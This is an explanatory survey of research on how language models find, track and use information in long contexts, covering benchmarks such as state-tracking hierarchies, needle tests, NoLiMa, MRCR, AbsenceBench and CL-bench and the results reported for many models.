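In the first experiment, the model had to name a word that could come next in the walk. Lepori and colleagues varied only where the walk appeared. In one condition, it formed the start of the model's own reply, so the model could continue it directly. In the other, it was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's answer. Across 1,000 arrangements of words for each model and layout, the models reliably named a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the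 second.

The delay did not damage the representations. Both measures were about the same in the two conditions, and any small difference favoured the condition in which the models did badly. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 tokens didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representation of the grid was largely inert when the model had to use it later.

But the models may have continued the walk without using the grid. Any word that has already followed the current word in the walk is a valid next word, so an induction head could find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Formatting tokens between the walk and the answer remove that easy match, which may explain some of the gap between the conditions.

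### Using the grid for a new task

The second experiment makes copying much less useful. In this task, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, the model reads a walk and then a few examples of a rule that maps one word to another. For instance, the rule may be to go two steps down the grid, which takes "city" to "wing". The model must then apply the rule to a word that wasn't in the examples. Words two steps apart never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model has to use their places on the grid.

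All four open models did poorly. Their best results were on the small grid, where they reached about 40 per cent accuracy for rules of one or two steps. Even these results are not clear evidence that they used the grid. For the one-step rule, a model that picked any neighbour it had seen in the walk would be right about 30 per cent of the time. For the two-step rule, six examples use 12 of the small grid's 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

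Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't learn the rule from the examples. They described the grid outright, listing each word with its coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the small grid, so difficulty learning the rule can't explain all of the poor results. To test whether the models had failed to connect the examples with the walk, the researchers also put solved cases of the whole task at the start of the prompt, but the models still did poorly.

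When the words from the walk appeared again in the examples, their representations matched the grid less well than before, which may explain what goes wrong. The word "city" in an example has information about the grid only if attention brings that information forward from the walk. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making it available to earlier layers might help. If the model works out the grid only in its late layers, the early layers at later positions cannot read it. A probe does not have this limit, because researchers can apply it at any layer and position.

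They then gave the task to four frontier models of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. These are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could in principle write down the grid and refer back to it. Many of them did markedly better than the open models when the words were in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on the grids.

The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt described the grid, so they had no trouble with the rule. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. They still made mistakes, even though the marking accepted descriptions that put the words in the wrong places. Hints about the layout improved their results on the main task. Most of their errors therefore seem to come from failing to work out the grid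 in a form they could use.

It is less clear how much the written reasoning helped. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better. The researchers had no access to these models' internal states, so they could not tell whether a model that failed had represented the grid without using it. The several generations of models released since then may do better.

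### Following changes through a long document

Most documents state their facts more openly than a random walk does, but they are often difficult because the facts keep changing. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced a benchmark for this in November 2026. The institute's announcement, *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026), gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary a knife right before a murder. A reader who misses the handover will suspect the wrong person. The benchmark is unrelated to STATE-Bench, also from 2026, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes as a test of changes that an AI agent makes to its environment with software tools.

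*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) divides state-tracking problems into four levels according to what the answer depends on. The names of the levels come from algebra.

| Level | Example of a change | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | None: a variable keeps its first value | Any statement of the value |
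| Aperiodic | "Alice enters the canteen" | The latest statement about Alice |
| Soluble | Add 5 to *x* | The last fresh value of *x* and every addition since |
| General finite | Alice and Carol change places | The chain of swaps that led to the present arrangement |

The brass-key story belongs to the second level. Each handover names the person who receives the key, so a model that finds the last handover can answer "Ines" without using the fact that Tomas once had the key. If the text had said that Tomas and Ines swapped keys, the answer would depend on what each of them held beforehand, which might depend on an earlier swap.

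One version of the test describes people moving between rooms. To make Alice and Carol change places, the text uses a third person, Taylor. Taylor moves to Alice's current location, Alice moves to Carol's, and Carol moves to Taylor's. The sentence about Carol doesn't name a room. To find Carol's room, the model has to work out where Taylor was, which depends on where Alice was when Taylor moved, and that may depend on many earlier moves.

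Petty and colleagues started with the hardest problems and replaced the swaps with simpler changes to make the other three versions. All four versions have the same number of variables and place the changes at the same points, so those factors cannot explain a difference in accuracy. The problems contain from 8 to 64,000 changes. They also calculated the share of steps at which altering a value could affect the final result. The median was 8 per cent for the two easier levels and about 75 per cent for the two harder ones. A model can therefore ignore most of the document in the easier problems and still get the right answer.

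Four recent frontier models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) each had to write out the final state. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On the soluble and general finite problems, they got worse as the input grew, and accuracy fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Chance is close to zero here because the models had no list of answers to choose from. Inputs of this length fit easily into a million-token window.

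Two much smaller models, both versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, scored about 90 per cent on aperiodic problems but did no better than chance on general finite problems of any length.

This pattern fits what Tang and colleagues found inside models. Gathering the relevant statements at the end is enough when the latest one gives the answer, but a model has to follow a chain of swaps in order. Petty and colleagues also draw on theoretical work showing that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no standard transformer can solve general finite problems of every length in a single pass. Written reasoning can relax this limit by letting the model work through the changes in text, but the model may then have to write out thousands of steps without a mistake.

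The calculation is easy for ordinary software. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a fixed rule picked out the two items swapped in each line of a document, and a short program carried out the swaps. This solved all 15 test documents, in a median of 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 events. But the rule works only when every line has the same format, while a language model can at least attempt the task when the events are described in ordinary prose.

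Outside the benchmark, the harder levels matter more for some texts than for others. In a set of short Python programs, Petty and colleagues found many in which hardly any step affected the result and many in which almost every step did. They leave open how often ordinary documents contain such chains. A contract amended twice is probably more like the aperiodic problems, but an account balance after hundreds of transactions depends on all of them.

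The benchmark also provides direct evidence that wording matters. Petty and colleagues wrote each problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people in rooms. The underlying changes were identical, so a model that used only the content should have done equally well on all of them. Pretrained open models did much better with "special magic numbers" hidden in an essay, a format from an older long-context test called RULER, than with spreadsheet cells. Small models solved almost all the r-trivial problems in the RULER format but were close to chance in the spreadsheet format. The difference was less extreme in the 7-billion-parameter models, but they too handled longer sequences in the RULER format than in the spreadsheet format.

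A model could also do well on aperiodic problems by always taking the last value the text gives for a variable. In the brass-key story, this habit would lead to a mistake if the text went on, "On Wednesday Pavel joked that he had the brass key." *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* describes test questions of this kind, which it calls anti-update probes. They include a later mention that does not change the fact.

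## Does finding the right passage show that the model understood it?

To follow the brass key through a long document, a model first has to find the sentences that mention the key. Developers usually measure this with needle tests. The best models now get nearly everything right on the original version of these tests, but they may do so by matching words in the question to words in the hidden sentence. Researchers have therefore built versions in which matching words isn't enough.

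### The original test

Greg Kamradt published the original needle test in 2023, using essays by the investor Paul Graham as the long text, or haystack. A tester inserts an unrelated sentence, the needle, into the haystack and asks a question about it, then repeats this with haystacks of other lengths and the needle in other positions. The sentence about Dolores Park that Wu and colleagues used to study retrieval heads is a typical needle. It names the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the question asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

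Nearly all of the question's words therefore appear in the needle. This lexical overlap gives the model an easy way to find the right place. If the model then starts its answer with the same phrasing, an induction head can copy the rest from the needle, whatever the sentence means.

A correct answer, like a word-for-word repetition, shows that the model had access to the passage, perhaps across hundreds of thousands of tokens. Mai and Attia point out in *HELM Long Context*, an introduction to a Stanford leaderboard, that earlier long-context models sometimes failed even at this. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used what the passage says or only reproduced it.

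The needle may also stand out too much. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises the test because the needle is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to retrieve. One Claude model wrote that its needle seemed out of place.

According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Brazilian models, most current models score above 98 per cent on the plain needle test. The Sabiá-4 developers now use harder tests as well, because the old one hardly distinguishes between models. Some of the tests meant to replace it have the same problem. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of long-context tests, leaves out one group of tasks from the older RULER benchmark because frontier models already scored close to the maximum on them.

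### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the lexical overlap, so that the question and the needle share no important words. One needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and infer that someone who lives next to it has been there.

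The researchers tested models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, hiding the needles in text from books. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Short texts | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |

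At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts, although texts of that length filled no more than a quarter of their context windows. Modarressi and colleagues defined each model's effective length as the longest text at which it kept at least 85 per cent of its short-text score. For GPT-4o, this was 8,000 tokens.

Chroma, a company whose own study is discussed below, objects that 72.4 per cent of the NoLiMa pairs require outside knowledge, such as where an opera house is, so a low score could reflect ignorance of European landmarks. But GPT-4o had the knowledge, since it answered almost every question correctly when the text was short. Its score fell when the text was longer, even though the added text contained nothing that changed the answer.

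When Modarressi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the opera house by name, its accuracy stayed close to perfect at 32,000 tokens. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence that contained a key word from the question, accuracy fell further. So these models relied heavily on shared words to find a passage in a long text, though they could manage without them in a short one.

Written reasoning helped less than one might expect. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 99.9 per cent on short texts but about 31 per cent at 32,000 tokens. A model can reason from Dresden to the opera house, but it has to think of the right landmark before it has found the sentence that mentions it.

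All of these models are several generations old, and the large developers seem to publish other long-context scores instead of NoLiMa, but there are recent results for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 per cent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 per cent at 32,000. On a question-answering task from RULER, where the question and the passage share words, the same model fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent. The newer but smaller Qwen3-4B fell further on NoLiMa, from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. Shared words may not explain the whole gap between the two tests, because the tests also differ in other ways and these models were already weak on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens.

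### Similar passages and misleading ones

NoLiMa compares questions that share words with the needle to questions that don't, but most real questions fall in between. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models on questions with varying degrees of similarity to the needle. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers conclude that a long context window can't replace a good search system. It has published the code, so others can check the results.

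For each of two haystacks, Chroma's researchers wrote one question and eight needles that answered it with varying directness. They measured how similar each needle was to the question using embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. In short texts, the better language models could answer even with the least similar needles. As the texts grew longer, accuracy fell faster for these needles than for the others. Each question and needle stayed the same at every length, so the difficulty of the pair can't explain the fall.

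Chroma's result is weaker evidence about wording than NoLiMa's, because embeddings reflect meaning as well as vocabulary. Chroma also describes its less similar needles as more ambiguous, and a person might hesitate over an ambiguous sentence too after reading a hundred pages.

The same study tested distractors, passages that resemble the needle without answering the question. The question was, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" According to the needle, the classmate's best tip was to write every week. Chroma wrote four distractors:

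1. the best tip from a college professor
2. the worst advice from the college classmate
3. the best advice from a classmate in high school
4. advice from the college classmate that the writer once thought was the best, "but not anymore"

A single distractor reduced accuracy, and all four reduced it further, especially in long texts. The fourth distractor repeats the question's phrase "best writing advice I got from my college classmate" exactly, whereas the needle has "tip" and "received". A model that only counted matching words should have chosen this distractor over the needle. But in the example for which Chroma gives details, the wrong answers came mostly from distractors 2 and 3. If the numbers follow the order in which Chroma lists them, the models often overlooked "worst" and "high school" but overlooked "not anymore" less often. So their mistakes don't fit either pure word matching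 or careful reading very well.

When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. A score that counts both as errors does not show this difference, which matters a good deal to users.

Chroma also tested whether a needle is easier to find when it stands out. In the Paul Graham essays, models did better with needles about search technology than with needles about writing, as critics of the original test would predict. In a haystack of research papers, the needle's topic made little difference. Chroma has no explanation for why all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences, which should make a stray sentence harder to notice.

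### The second poem about tapirs

In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), several passages match the question equally well. Google researchers introduced the test, and OpenAI released an open version in 2025. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing and makes some requests more than once. In an example from Mai and Attia, the user ends by asking for the second poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce it.

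The model must also put a given string of random characters before the poem, or it scores zero. If the string is there, a program scores the answer by how closely its text matches the right poem. A model can get partial credit for a poem with a few mistakes, so an average of 90 per cent doesn't mean it picked the right poem nine times out of ten. The open version has settings with two, four and eight needles. *TrajLong* (2026) describes it as a test of retrieval with "order-sensitive disambiguation".

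All of the poems match a search for "tapirs", so lexical overlap can narrow the choice but can't identify the right one. The model also has to connect each poem with its place in the series, perhaps using labels like those that mark the third pair in a list. The plain needle test doesn't require this binding. But the order of the poems depends only on how the conversation is arranged, so the model can pick the right one without understanding what any of them says.

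Scores on the eight-needle version rose quickly in 2026, though not for every developer. The table gives them as percentages:

| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 96.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | – | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 |
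| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |

Most of these figures come from the developers, and other sites have also published them. CodingFleet, which sells coding tools, reproduces OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 with its rivals, and the programmer Simon Willison relays the scores for GPT-6 Astra. The figures for Opus 4.6 at 256,000 and one million tokens come from the technology site All Things How. Companies may have run the test with different settings, so small differences between their scores mean little.

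So OpenAI's best models come close to solving MRCR at lengths where GPT-5.4 failed. GPT-6 Astra already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent on MRCR at one million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Opus 4.6 reached more than 75 per cent, but its successor, Opus 4.7, lost most of the gain. Between those two Opus models, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 80.8 to 87.6 per cent. A model has to use the code in its window to fix a fault, so it can get better at working with supplied text while getting worse at picking out the right duplicate. A low MRCR score is therefore not good evidence that a model understands less of what it reads.

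### Noticing what is missing

In all of these tests, the model searches for something that is in the text. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) instead gave a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. In the brass-key story, a missing line might be "On Tuesday Tomas gave it to Ines."

The test materials were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens, including both copies. The score, called F1, is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few that aren't missing, so a model can't score well by repeating the whole poem.

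Of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2 per cent when it used written reasoning. It scored 95.4 per cent on the number sequences and 87.3 on the poems, but 30.9 on the code, where no model exceeded 40 per cent. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, had a perfect score on the needle test at a similar length but scored 14.7 per cent on this test.

To test whether the task was harder than finding one needle simply because it involved many changes, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate as they had removed lines. Three models scored about 99.5 per cent at finding the insertions in the poems and at least 86.2 per cent in the code. Their scores were on average 56.9 per cent lower when they had to find omissions.

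Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause. An inserted line has its own position, which an attention head can find. A deleted line leaves no position in the second copy for the head to find. The line is still in the first copy, but the model computed its activations there before reaching the second copy, so they can't encode that the line is missing later. To solve the task, the model has to search the second copy for each line of the first and detect when there is no match.

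To test their explanation, the researchers marked every gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1, though the scores were still far from perfect. With a marker, the model can take the line just before the gap, find it in the first copy, and repeat what came next, much as an induction head would. But the marker also shows exactly where to look, which would help a human reader too, so the improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

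The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are missing, several are often adjacent, so a model can copy them together. Written reasoning raised scores by only 7.9 per cent on average and added about 8,000 tokens, which is longer than the prompt. Some models may have been writing out the document again to compare the copies. An ordinary computer program can find the missing lines almost instantly.

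This failure doesn't show that the models misunderstood the poems, because someone who understands a poem well might not notice a missing line. The test also covers only deleted text, not a missing step in an argument. But the failure does show that a model's success at finding a passage is weak evidence that it can report when one is missing, which matters if a user asks whether a contract lacks a cancellation clause. Newer models may do much better, but the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* covers only 14 models and still has Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top.

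### Beginning, middle and end

Older models often found a passage more easily near the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". More recent attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. Chroma put the target passage at 11 different positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. But in another Chroma test, models had to copy a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came early.

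In NoLiMa, the length of the text affected accuracy more than the position of the needle on the harder questions, which take two steps of inference. A longer text lowered accuracy even when the needle was near the end.

The way a model represents position may still cause some of the trouble. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* presents a method that adjusts this representation according to the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5 to 46.1 per cent. The text and the question were the same, so at least part of the original failure came from how the model handled position. Even with the method, however, Qwen3-4B reached only 8.3 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

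### From finding to using

If a model gives a wrong answer about a long text, it may have failed to find the relevant passage or failed to use it. One way to tell is to give the model only that passage. Chroma did this with 306 questions about a user's past chats. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while the parts needed for the answer came to about 300. All the models did much better when given only those parts.

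One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chats didn't give the dates. Models could generally answer such questions when given only the relevant lines, so Claude Sonnet 4 probably failed to find the dates.

Conversely, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes models that find the right information but still do worse in a longer text. Some tasks also require little searching. On the harder state-tracking problems of Petty and colleagues, for example, frontier models fell to chance at lengths where finding a single needle is easy.

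*LongSocialBench* (2026) tests how well models understand long online threads. With the whole thread in its window, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 per cent, and 66.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Written reasoning adds nothing to the thread, so the model must have improved by using the thread better or searching it more thoroughly.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to examine both abilities at once by requiring the model to answer the question and cite the needle that supports its answer. This would expose a lucky guess, but a model could choose an answer first and then look for a sentence to support it. One version therefore adds a second needle that contradicts common knowledge. If a text placed the Semper Opera House in Vienna, for example, a model that used the text would name Yuki when asked who had been to Vienna, while a model that relied on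 its weights would still connect her with Dresden.

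## Can a model draw correct conclusions from material it has only just been given?

Language models can draw correct conclusions from material they have only just read, but they become unreliable when the material is long or an answer has to meet many conditions at once. The brass-key story is too short to show this. With a real contract or product manual, a model may answer correctly without relying on the text, because it has probably seen thousands of similar documents in training. To find out what a model can do with new material, researchers need long, realistic documents whose contents cannot already be in its weights.

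### A benchmark of invented knowledge

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write such documents for CL-bench, a benchmark that appeared in February 2026. It has 500 documents, or contexts, and 1,899 tasks, with several tasks for each context. The input for a task averages 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000, so it fits easily into a current model's window. The experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

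They kept the answers out of the models' weights in three ways. They invented some material, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. They altered other material, such as a historical event or a mathematical definition. The rest came from obscure or very recent sources, such as manuals for newly released products.

To check that the tasks depend on the documents, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, the best model in their main test, 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their documents. It solved 0.9 per cent of them, compared with 23.7 per cent of all tasks when it had the documents, so very little of its success can have come from its weights alone. The control covers only one model. It also doesn't measure how much of a typical answer GPT-5.1 could get right without the document, because an answer that misses a single criterion counts as a failure.

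The tasks fall into four categories:

| Category | Example | Average input (tokens) | Solved by GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Judge a case under an invented legal system | 8,300 | 25.3 |
| Rule system application | Analyse a position in a new game | 12,200 | 23.7 |
| Procedural task execution | Find a fault with the help of a product manual | 8,500 | 23.8 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Work out a law from experimental data | 16,700 | 18.1 |

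Ten leading models of 2025, all using written reasoning, solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1 per cent, fewer tasks than its predecessor.

The models did worst on empirical discovery and simulation, where they solved 11.8 per cent on average, about 6 points less than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of inference, since the model has to discover a pattern in data or reason inside a simulated environment, whereas in the other three categories it applies rules given in the document. But these inputs are also the longest on average, and scores fell with length throughout the benchmark, so the kind of inference may not explain the whole gap.

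Two groups of tasks about law make a cleaner comparison. In one group, the document sets out provisions like a reference manual, and the model has to find the right one and apply it. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. In the other, the model has to advise on a complicated case, which means identifying the parties, weighing the evidence and reasoning from legal principles. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on these. Looking up a rule and applying it seems to be much easier for models than exercising judgement with principles they have just read.

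### How strict scoring lowers the totals

A response to a CL-bench task gets no credit unless it passes all the criteria for that task, according to a guide to the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average and as many as 114. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about the response, such as whether it gives the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as the document states it.

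A simple calculation shows how much this rule matters. If a model has the same independent chance *p* of meeting each of *n* criteria, then

*P*(solved) = *p*ⁿ

With 16.6 criteria per task, a model that independently meets each one 90 per cent of the time would solve about 17 per cent of tasks, which is also the average score on CL-bench. At 95 per cent, it would solve about 43 per cent. In practice the criteria are not independent, since one misunderstanding can cause an answer to fail several of them, and tasks differ in how many they have. We therefore can't infer from this calculation how many criteria the models actually met, but a score of 17 per cent is compatible with answers that are mostly right. *ContextGuard* (2026), which proposes a way for models to audit their own answers, accordingly treats CL-bench as a "strict requirement-satisfaction problem".

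Some of the criteria concern format, and between 33 and 46 per cent of failed answers, depending on the model, broke a formatting instruction. In one case, Kimi K2 gave accurate historical information and failed only because it broke strict layout rules. The published counts don't show how often format alone caused a failure, because most failed answers have several faults. But even if format alone had caused every failure that included a format error, GPT-5.1 would still have failed about half of the tasks for other reasons.

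The experts mostly marked answers against requirements that a reader could have worked out from the material. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements from the benchmark and could trace 95.5 per cent of them to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. Only 0.4 per cent could not have come from the context, and the remaining excerpts were too short to judge. The same study tried twelve existing methods for helping models with such tasks and found only limited gains over putting the full document in the window.

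GPT-5.1 marks the answers, including its own. Dou and colleagues also had two other models mark them, and these agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90 per cent of the time. Human annotators reviewed 100 of GPT-5.1's judgements and found more than 90 per cent of them correct. These checks support the overall results, but a few per cent of wrong marks could still change the order of models whose scores are within a point or two of each other.

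A more serious gap is that Dou and colleagues did not test any people, although they describe learning from context as something people do naturally. They explain that the experts who wrote the material would not be impartial subjects and that other people might lack the background to follow it. Without a human score under the same rule, it is hard to say whether 23.7 per cent is far below what a careful reader would achieve.

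The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8 per cent, which put it eighth of 36 models. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 15.8 per cent in the original test. Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current models may well do better.

### Ignoring the text and misusing it

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. They distinguish answers that ignored relevant information in the context from answers that used the information wrongly. Here are the results for the best and worst of the OpenAI models they tested and for two others, as percentages of each model's failed answers:

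| Model | Context ignored | Context misused | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 |
| o3 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 |

The rows add up to more than 100 because one answer can have several faults. In at least 17 per cent of its failed answers, GPT-5.1 must have both ignored one part of the context and misused another.

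Among failed tasks, models with higher scores tended to ignore the context less often, but every model misused it in at least 60 per cent. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models have become better at attending to the relevant information but still have difficulty interpreting and applying it. The contrast arises partly because these rates count only failures. Across all tasks, GPT-5.1 misused the context in about 47 per cent and ignored it in about 42 per cent, while Doubao 1.6 misused it in about 55 per cent and ignored it in about 57 per cent. GPT-5.1, the stronger model, therefore does both less often, although the gap between the two models is larger for ignoring the context than for misusing it.

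One failure by Gemini 3 Pro shows how the two faults can occur together. The context was the programmer's manual for an invented fleet of delivery drones. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini correctly refused to use it. It should then have written a safe alternative using only the manual's commands, but it left out the required request for permission to enter the airspace, even though its explanation cited a related error code. It also didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, both of which the user had supplied. The answer met two of the four criteria.

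Gemini found the relevant part of the manual and mentioned the error code, but the mention made no difference to the instructions it wrote. To refuse the request, however, it had to compare the request with the manual, because it could not otherwise have known that the command didn't exist.

In another task, Gemini 3 Pro read the transcript of a video and had to explain the formula 2 × 21 × 13 + 1 = 547. It correctly stated what each factor stood for, which it could not have done just by copying the formula.

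### Does length do harm by itself?

Most models on CL-bench solved about 25 to 35 per cent of tasks when the context was shorter than 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 per cent when it was longer than 32,000. This drop may occur because longer documents come with harder problems. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du, Tian and colleagues, controls for this by lengthening short problems without changing the questions.

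The researchers put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays in between. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs and an artificial task in which the model read the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted the recitation as wrong if it differed from the original at all.

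At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as when the input was short, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent. On the sums, about 7,000 tokens reduced its accuracy by 59 per cent from a baseline of 96 per cent, while its recitation score fell by only 8 per cent.

The essays could have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, *x*₁ is 100, *x*₂ equals *x*₁ and *x*₃ is *x*₂ + 46. The model answered 146 when there were no spaces. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, but then said it could not work out *x*₃ because it did not have the value of *x*₂.

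The researchers then prevented the model from attending to the filler, so that the only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. It also fell when they put the information after the filler, immediately before the question. So neither distraction nor distance can fully explain the drop.

The claim of "perfect retrieval" has a weakness, because Du and colleagues tested recitation separately from problem-solving. A perfect recitation shows that a model can find the information when asked to repeat it, but not that it looked the information up properly while solving the problem. The example with *x*₂ is stronger evidence than the scores, because the model wrote down the value it needed and then failed to use it.

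The effect also varies greatly between models. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost only 1 point on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini improved by 6.2 points on school mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, a drop so much larger than the others that it may have a cause specific to that model or prompt. All of these models are several generations old.

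### Two meanings of "retrieval"

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, published by Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues in October 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but the two papers mean different things by "retrieval". Du and colleagues mean the model's ability to find something in its own context window, while Banerjee and colleagues mean the work of the search program that picks which passages the model sees in retrieval-augmented generation.

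Banerjee and colleagues used a collection of 609 news articles and questions that each required two to four facts from different articles. The search program selected ten passages for each question. These passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82 per cent of questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19 per cent. A program that selects text by its similarity to the question cannot determine in advance which combination of facts the answer will require.

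They then compared answers based on the ten passages with answers based on full articles, using 50 of the questions:

| Model | Ten passages from the search (% correct) | Full articles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 78 |

The comparison favours the full articles, because the researchers included every article with a necessary fact, along with 20 others, whereas the search program had to find the facts among all 609. A fairer test used questions about research papers, with the same 11 papers available in both conditions. Five models still did better with the full papers, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test had just 38 answerable questions.

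These results don't conflict with those of Du and colleagues, because a search program can fail to supply a fact and a model can also fail to use a fact it has. Banerjee and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence of a bottleneck in processing, and their own experiments include failures that no search program could have caused. In one test, they put two relevant sentences into a book-length text and asked the model to cite both. GPT-4o cited the main sentence 71.3 per cent of the time but the other only 20.9 per cent. GPT-5 cited each at least 95 per cent of the time.

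The papers may differ on whether length alone still does much harm to recent models. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts in a long list of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98 per cent of the time at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Models of this generation can therefore draw a simple conclusion from two distant sentences with very little loss of accuracy. However, the test used only ten different pairs of facts, and they stood out from the rest of the list. Petty and colleagues found with their chains of swaps that newer models still fail at much shorter lengths when the conclusion depends on many steps.

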